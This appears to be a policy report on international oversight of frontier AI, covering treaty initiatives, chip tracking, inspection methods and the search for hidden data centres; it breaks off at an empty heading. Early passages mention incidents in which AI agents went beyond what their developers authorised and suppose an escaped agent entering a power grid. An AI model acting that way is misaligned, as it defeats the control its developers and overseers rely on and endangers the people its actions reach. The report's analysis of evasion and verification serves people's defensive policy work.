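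The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
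- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

On the day of the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the statement. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and the statement remained open to others. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. As Hindustan Times (2026) notes, the statement is not binding, creates no agency and gives no figures for the thresholds.

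Its wording about the institution is cautious. An institution that enables verification might send inspectors, or it might only provide methods for countries to check each other. The signatories asked for a possible rule and a possible way to check it. If a model crossed a threshold, governments would meet to decide how to respond, and they might not stop the developer.

Most of this is about loss of control. In the incidents that prompted it, agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and nobody had set out to use them for harm. The signatories insisted that AI must stay under human direction but did not mention chips, hidden projects or open-weight models. Pre-deployment testing and incident reporting would also do more to prevent harm from careless developers than from malicious ones.

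However, an agent that can break into a company by accident could probably do it for a criminal too, so a test that reveals the first danger also helps reveal the second. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how France raised misuse more directly when it brought frontier AI to the UN Security Council on 23 September. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible, which would make AI a matter of international security and so the Council's business. Kratsios replied that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

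AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China made a narrower arrangement with each other. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

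The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped and got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026) reports a similar argument that the researcher Christopher LaRoche made in November, along with some doubts. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model or an intrusion carried out with AI might count as an incident, and in those cases the channel would help against misuse, but neither government would use it to report its own secret project.

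The next steps were modest. Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control.

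Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The article doesn't explain how either side would check this. Even if both kept the promise, a military could still build a dangerous system, and a person could still choose to use it. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

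At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. A good auditor might find that a model's safeguards are easy to defeat, but the accord does not make the company answerable to anyone abroad.

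### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held their summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments there to produce, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. He wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses.

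This is a request for negotiations, not a treaty. The organisers did not intend the summit to produce binding rules. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terminology so that national systems could work together; he did not propose a single model for every country. Berliner Zeitung describes the hosts' closing declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. The newspaper found no evidence that the United States or China had promised to take part.

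Guterres's optimistic timetable allows a year for agreeing on a framework, which governments would then have to put into practice. If the compute behind frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will quadruple in that year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and plans to recommend that his successor give close attention to the control of AI, but the successor will have no more power than he had to make the two leading countries negotiate.

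### Why governments might join or refuse

The table shows that the main initiatives overlap little in membership. The only one that commits both the United States and China has no other participants.

| Initiative | United States | China | Europe | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI security institutes, 2024 | Founding member | Not a founder | EU, France and Britain among the founders | Common testing methods |
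| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a member | Founder and host | No EU country among the original signatories | Training, technology and joint projects |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | European Commission and eight EU governments signed; France and Britain did not | A request to explore an institution |
| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Takes part | Takes part | No role | Talks and warnings about incidents |

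The United States has the most to lose from a body with real powers. Inspectors would spend much of their time in American companies, and any general limit on training would restrain those companies first. Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories in the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will see a limit on its own companies as a security risk, at least if it doubts that China would comply.

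However, Washington has not refused all cooperation. When the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that the world needed international regimes that encourage AI instead of strangling it (VOV World, 2025). The administration is also willing to compare testing methods with China. It might accept more if American companies wanted one set of tests instead of many national ones, or if it decided it could not trust Chinese promises without inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

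China has shown more interest in international institutions, especially one that it hosts. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented the new organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Leading it gives China influence over standards and a chance to supply technology to countries that American policy has neglected. China can do this without opening its own laboratories, and the organisation promises to respect national sovereignty.

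Beijing would probably want something in return for inspections, most obviously better access to chips. Xi has publicly criticised American export restrictions, and the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls Nvidia's second-tier chip. If inspectors counted China's chips while the United States kept restricting them, Beijing would see the inspections as a way of keeping China behind. Washington would be reluctant to relax the restrictions until inspectors had proved they could find a hidden project. Each side would be waiting for the other to give up its advantage first, as with the Baruch Plan.

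A strong body would be much easier for the European Union to accept. The EU has a large market and few frontier developers, so it would learn about the models its citizens use while exposing few of its own companies to oversight. The Netherlands could also contribute its knowledge of chip-making machines. But European governments know they depend on American suppliers, and threatening to close the EU market would be risky because those suppliers might leave first. According to SecurityWeek, Macron used a G7 meeting to urge the United States not to keep its most advanced AI to itself, and said France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation broke down.

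France promotes the Paris Call and took the subject to the Security Council, so its absence from the Finnish and Norwegian statement does not mean that it opposes oversight. Britain's position is less clear. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* (2025) reports that Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025 because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Britain might therefore prefer a body with definite security tasks to another general appeal.

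Smaller states face risks from systems they did not build and cannot inspect. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the September statement because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards need international cooperation. Many poorer governments are at least as worried about being left out. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, though the declaration names no donors. Participants in Bridgetown suggested that countries in a region share a pool of AI chips. Such pools would add to the world's computing power, but inspectors could monitor a few shared centres more easily than many private ones.

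Offers like these may decide which bodies smaller states support, though a state can support more than one. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the September statement and also belong to China's organisation. The United Arab Emirates, which also signed, matters because it is building very large data centres with American chips. Inspectors would have something substantial to examine there if the Emirates let them in and Washington did not object.

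## Tracking chips and checking declared AI work

An inspector at a declared data centre needs to know which chips should be there and what they have been doing. This is easier if someone has tracked the chips since they left the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for suspicious buildings, partly because a developer could spread one training run across many sites that may each look unremarkable.

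### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, using ASML's machines to print the circuits on silicon wafers. Factories then cut the wafers into chips and package each with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. TSMC also dominates this packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Newcomers struggle to enter the market because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years of practice to run well.

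A chip registry could therefore begin at a few sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. That could change if better training methods allowed simpler chips to do the same work.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such a registry could work. Inspectors would count the wafers coming off each production line, perhaps with continuous video of the most important machines. Each company that handled the wafers or chips afterwards would have to account for them, and if any disappeared, the last company to hold them would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the registry would record that owner's name beside the identity number burned into the chip. The owner would have to report any later sale or damage, and inspectors would sometimes ask to see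 randomly chosen chips.

An owner could still claim that a fire had destroyed 2,000 chips and then sell them secretly. Shavit proposes that inspectors investigate any large loss, but a long series of small losses would be harder to tell from ordinary breakdowns.

The registry would also have to include Chinese factories, because monitoring TSMC would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. Owners of chips already in use would have to declare them when an agreement began, and inspectors would have to search separately for any undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

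### How location checks work

The simplest way to confirm a chip's location would be to visit it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately, if governments allowed it, by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. A chip can also help prove its location remotely, which would make many visits unnecessary.

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 kilometres of the server. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. A smuggler therefore could not make a chip in Shenzhen answer a server in Singapore fast enough to appear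 local.

However, the smuggler might extract the chip's key and put it in another device in Singapore, which would then respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem.

The method is also imprecise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. It might not be enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

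Nvidia already offers chip-monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that Nvidia's tracking software estimates a chip's location from network delays and data about how the chip is running. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

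TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start.

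A smuggler would presumably not install the program, so Nvidia might learn more from chips that never report than from those that do. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. For example, a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. The new American restrictions on remote access are meant to prevent this.

### Chip-tracking law in 2026

The main American proposal for tracking chips, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December 2026. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill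 every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. The House committee on competition with China says the act provides for location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea describes it as light regulation that does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

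The wording that the committee approved in March explains the difference. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this wording lets the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of security mechanism, including remote location checks and "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Eastland describes the version going into the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which appears to leave the department a similar choice.

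Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that periodic audits might be predictable. An owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day or hide others. The Commerce Department could prevent this by ordering random visits, but under the March wording it would have up to a year after the act became law to impose any mechanism.

Companies have also disputed whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to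 a request for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for a basic form of tracking.

The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines if their information led to a successful smuggling case, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. The bill then went to the House.

None of this would give a global oversight body its own registry. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips that leave the United States, not those in American data centres or those made in China. American officials would hold the information and might not want to share it. The act could still leave a future body with tested technology and several years of export records.

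### Inside a declared facility

Inspectors at a declared facility have to find out whether the chips did the work the owner reported, whether that work obeyed the rules, and whether the chips also did something else. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is easiest to hide, so excellent checks on one of these points cannot make up for weak checks on another.

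They propose six layers of verification, any of which could in principle be enough on its own: functions built into chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their analysis covers only work that uses thousands of chips over several months. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every layer inspectors were using.

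#### Inspectors and cameras

Resident inspectors would compare the chips in the building with the registry and install cameras in housings that show whether anyone has opened them. They could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. For operators who do not want foreigners inside, Shavit suggests taking randomly chosen chips to a neutral site after removing the storage.

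These measures can confirm that the chips are still there and that nobody has tampered with them, but not what the chips are computing. As a last resort, the measures also let inspectors reliably confirm that a machine is off, because someone standing beside it can tell. *How to Catch a GPU* describes an arrangement in which owners would have to switch off any hardware whose work inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

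#### Power measurements

Chips use more power when they work harder, so inspectors could compare a data centre's power use with what its declared jobs should need. Baker and colleagues describe signs of hidden work, such as declared jobs running more slowly than they should, chips using too much power, or readings following an unexpected pattern.

Small measurement errors could hide a prohibited training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and the sensors can account for its work to within 5 per cent. The operator could then hide the work of 500 chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 500 H100s would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, enough to break the strictest proposed ban on new models. The same error would matter much less if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP.

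More sensors would reduce the error, but Baker and colleagues think small error margins might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

#### Network measurements

Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for instance, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside, so they could still serve users but could not usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

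A single group could still do some training by itself. In 100 days, 128 H100s could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little to train a frontier model but more than enough to adapt an existing model to a harmful purpose.

Inspectors could also record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes, but nobody can work out the data from it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

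This would make it harder for an operator to get the results of a secret job out unnoticed, but it would not stop them from running one. It depends on guards or cameras, because the device cannot detect someone walking out with a hard drive.

#### Functions built into chips

A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of every job the chip runs. A stricter version would stop the chip from working properly unless it regularly received permission. Building these checks into the chip would give inspectors the clearest view of what it had done, because they would not have to infer it from outside.

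But these functions have to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and may have a government's resources. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

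If chips need permission to run, whoever grants it would also have the power to shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. That might reassure the country that owns the chips, but it would make it harder to shut them down in response to a real violation.

#### The people who work there

Defeating any of these devices requires people, some of whom may reveal what was done. A government that wanted to disable the monitoring on its chips might need engineers to find a weakness, technicians to open the servers and managers to approve the work. Inspectors could interview staff regularly and in private, so that a potential whistleblower would not attract attention by meeting them. However, a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and fewer people may need to know as AI takes over more engineering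 work.

### Proving what a developer trained

Shavit proposes a way for a developer to prove what it trained without handing over the model or its data. It relies on the fact that the weights of a model are the result of its training data and settings. Someone who used different data would be very unlikely to end up with the same billions of numbers. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software pauses each chip briefly and takes a snapshot of whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory. The software stores a hash of the snapshot where the owner cannot change it.
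2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run. This contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, so it cannot quietly alter the transcript later.
3. The inspector chooses chips at random from the registry, checks their identity numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes of their snapshots.
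4. For each snapshot, the developer has to provide a transcript that explains it. If it cannot, the inspector has evidence of undeclared work.
5. The inspector chooses random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Computers that both sides trust start from the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded data and compare the result with the later checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, but they should be very close.
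6. If the transcript passes, the same computers check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance on total compute or on the kinds of data that the developer may use.

The inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so each of the 1,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one during the secret run. A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 would then have slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from that run. By examining about 240 chips, the inspector would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such snapshot.

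Shavit also estimates how many inspectors the world would need. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year, which would take about 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

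The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the threshold. Detecting runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which need a tenth as much computing, would require examining about ten times as many chips and take more than 2,000 people. In this calculation, detection is also guaranteed only for runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a snapshot from earlier in the run might come from a model that was still within the limit.

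### How many segments to repeat

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector repeats only some of the segments between checkpoints. Suppose a developer has falsified 5 per cent of the segments to hide the use of forbidden data. A randomly chosen segment then has a 95 per cent chance of being honest. The chance that 60 random segments are all honest is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has this chance of finding at least one false segment:

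1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The result is almost the same whether the run has 2,000 segments or 2 million, as long as the developer cannot predict which ones the inspector will choose. But it depends a lot on how much the developer has falsified. If only 1 per cent of the segments are false, 60 checks have a 45 per cent chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to get back to 95 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their hashes of network traffic and find that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one record in a thousand was false.

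Even a few checks could require a lot of computing. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 2,000 segments, repeating 60 of them takes 3 per cent of the original computing, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would occupy nearly 900 H100s for 100 days. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes.

The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails the test. If false segments failed only half the time, 60 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of catching the developer instead of 95 per cent. If the developer found a way to make every false segment pass, no number of checks would catch the developer.

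This is the scheme's biggest weakness. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test with fake transcripts, and Shavit leaves the design of a secure version as an open problem. A government might also be willing to spend as much on the fake transcript as on the real training. He suggests several ways to make this harder:

- The developer would have to start each run from random weights that the inspector could reproduce, so that it could not pass off one long run as several short ones.
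- It would give the inspector a hash of its data and settings before training, when it could not yet know what the snapshots would contain.
- The inspector would keep some of the tests secret, so that the developer could never be sure a fake would pass.

The early commitment is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the training data does not exist when the run begins. Developers now rely on this method to train models that reason through problems, so a scheme that could not handle it would miss an important part of frontier training.

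The same chips can also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell these from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could still ask whether a company's account of how it used its chips made sense. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest they might question a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

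### How to protect secrets during an inspection

A developer will not want to give an inspector its model weights. Shavit therefore proposes running the checks on a trusted cluster, a set of computers with no outside connection. The developer would load the real transcript there, and the computers would check whether it matched the hashes submitted earlier. The inspector would learn whether the transcript passed but would never see it.

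With such a cluster, the inspector fears that the developer will tamper with the results, and the developer fears that the inspector will steal the model. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control. The inspector's side would supply and guard the computers, while the developer's side would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people for hidden storage devices as they left. Smuggling out a model through "pass" or "fail" answers would take an enormous number of them, because each contains so little information.

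Some chips already have a feature for this purpose, called confidential computing. It lets two parties combine secret data in a program that both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that the technology can work between parties that cooperate, but it is weaker evidence of whether it would withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chips.

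Inspectors who only count chips have much less sensitive information to leak. Baker and colleagues consider the number and location of a company's chips much less valuable to a rival than its weights and algorithms, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### What is ready and what needs development

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. They still thought countries could probably verify many agreements at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access could often replace the missing technology. Baker and colleagues are similarly confident about the long term, but expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

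| Method | What it could confirm | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips, with cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Possible immediately, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Staff know of no violation | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Remote location checks | A chip is in roughly the right place | Software exists; defeating a state would need better protection of the chips' keys |
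| Limits on connections between groups of chips | The chips are not part of a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Hashes of traffic in and out of a data centre | The operator's records of that traffic are complete | A small team could build a demonstration device in a few months |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Each chip is doing its declared job | One design needed less than two years of development and testing, by a 2024 estimate |
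| Power and other physical sensors | No large amount of work is missing from the records | Technical problems remain, and inspectors may need millions of sensors |
| Repeating random training segments | The developer's account of its training is true | Needs trusted clusters and better defences against fake transcripts |
| Security functions inside chips | Complete records of each chip's work | Basic versions exist; strong ones may require new chips |

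The estimates in months and years cover how long the work would take once funded, so they don't give a completion date. The two-year estimate for the secure processor was made two years ago. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues were still estimating the cost of a first demonstration device for their own, simpler method.

A body founded soon would therefore have to rely mainly on human inspectors who count chips, watch camera footage and interview staff. These methods need the most access, which the United States and China are least willing to give. More advanced technology could make inspections less intrusive and easier to accept, but governments have little reason to pay for it until an agreement requires it.

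### A permitted job can still serve a harmful purpose

Even perfect checks would only show that a developer had obeyed the rules. Shavit notes that training a model to benefit society takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. With a verified transcript, inspectors could look at the data and might find, for example, that a model had learned from a large collection of software attacks. But a company that protects banks would want to train its model on that collection too, so banning its use would also handicap defenders. Testing what the finished model can do would help but would have the same problem, because a model that can find weaknesses to repair can also find them to exploit.

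An agreement that limits only training may still permit misuse. An intelligence agency, for example, could use an approved model in a declared data centre to plan cyberattacks. The chips would all be in the right place, and the power readings would match the declared work. To discover the purpose, inspectors would have to read what the agency had asked the model, and no government is likely to allow that.

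A dangerous job may also be too small for these checks to notice. Baker and colleagues warn that a frontier model might do harm without running on a large scale, and that a small operation could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Stricter methods, such as chips that record everything they do, might detect it, but they are the furthest from being ready.

Finally, records of the original chips won't show what a copy of the model is doing elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely guarded data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. That could work for a closed model whose developer wants to protect it anyway, but not for an open-weight model that its developer trained within the rules and then published.

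## Finding projects that nobody declared

Inspecting declared data centres, however thoroughly, does not reveal chips in undeclared buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for such buildings is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones would cost more if smaller numbers of chips mattered, but both would still work because inspectors would know which chips to watch. Yet two of the eight proposals the paper compares include no method for finding hidden sites. One of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

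### Chips with no known owner

The search could start with a count of the world's chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The paper treats that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

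The limit holds only if the known owners are honest. A government that worked with one of its own companies could take chips from the 15.7 million whose owner is on record. A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known, and Epoch had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much computing capacity can go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity appears in neither. Most of the smuggled chips may well be used for ordinary commercial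 work, but a secret project could buy from the same smugglers.

If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only need to search for chips already in circulation when the agreement began. That hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. But better training methods would make the surviving chips more useful every year.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI also surveys large AI data centres and has covered 96. Its researchers find candidates in public sources, then confirm the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. They use the cooling equipment outside a building to estimate how much power the computers inside use, and use the power to estimate how many chips there are. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment with the capacity of 199,000 H100s. It names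 Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

The 96 sites average about 157 MW of computing power, and few of their owners are trying to hide them, so the survey is weak evidence of how well the same methods would find a small or secret site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases. Epoch also says that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power.

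*How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, the power that 10,000 H100s need. A site using that much power usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment looks out of place. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

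A site with 1,000 H100s doesn't need the distinctive equipment. At 1 MW, it can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The 10 MW figure rests on very little testing. It comes from a program for recognising data centres that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that it relies on this single analysis. A better program, or an intelligence agency with better images, might find smaller sites.

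The limit also allows more computing each year, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028 with 395 MW of computing equipment. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Infrared images can help when a building looks ordinary. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider them particularly promising in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Drones and aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they still show only the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them. Satellites are harder to keep away, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could include a promise not to interfere with satellite observation, as nuclear arms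 treaties have done.

Satellites are most useful when someone already knows where to look. Wasil and colleagues mention that a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The site was already known, whereas an undeclared data centre could be almost anywhere with enough electricity.

These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that an owner who tried could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it expects the largest to be difficult to conceal. It also warns that researchers have not studied concealment enough to be confident about this range.

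### Electricity records

AI data centres use a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could therefore search its records for large customers with unusually steady demand. Wasil and colleagues add that accurate power readings would let inspectors estimate how much computing a site had done, although rough readings might reveal only large violations. Economists use a similar check when they compare China's reported growth with its energy consumption.

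But other businesses also use steady power. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. Smelters, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A data centre drawing 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100s, would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

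Utilities would also have to cooperate, and a government running a secret project could tell them not to. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in their records. Such sites have been unusual enough to attract attention, but they will stand out less if more ordinary data centres build their own power plants.

### Purchases, shipments and payments

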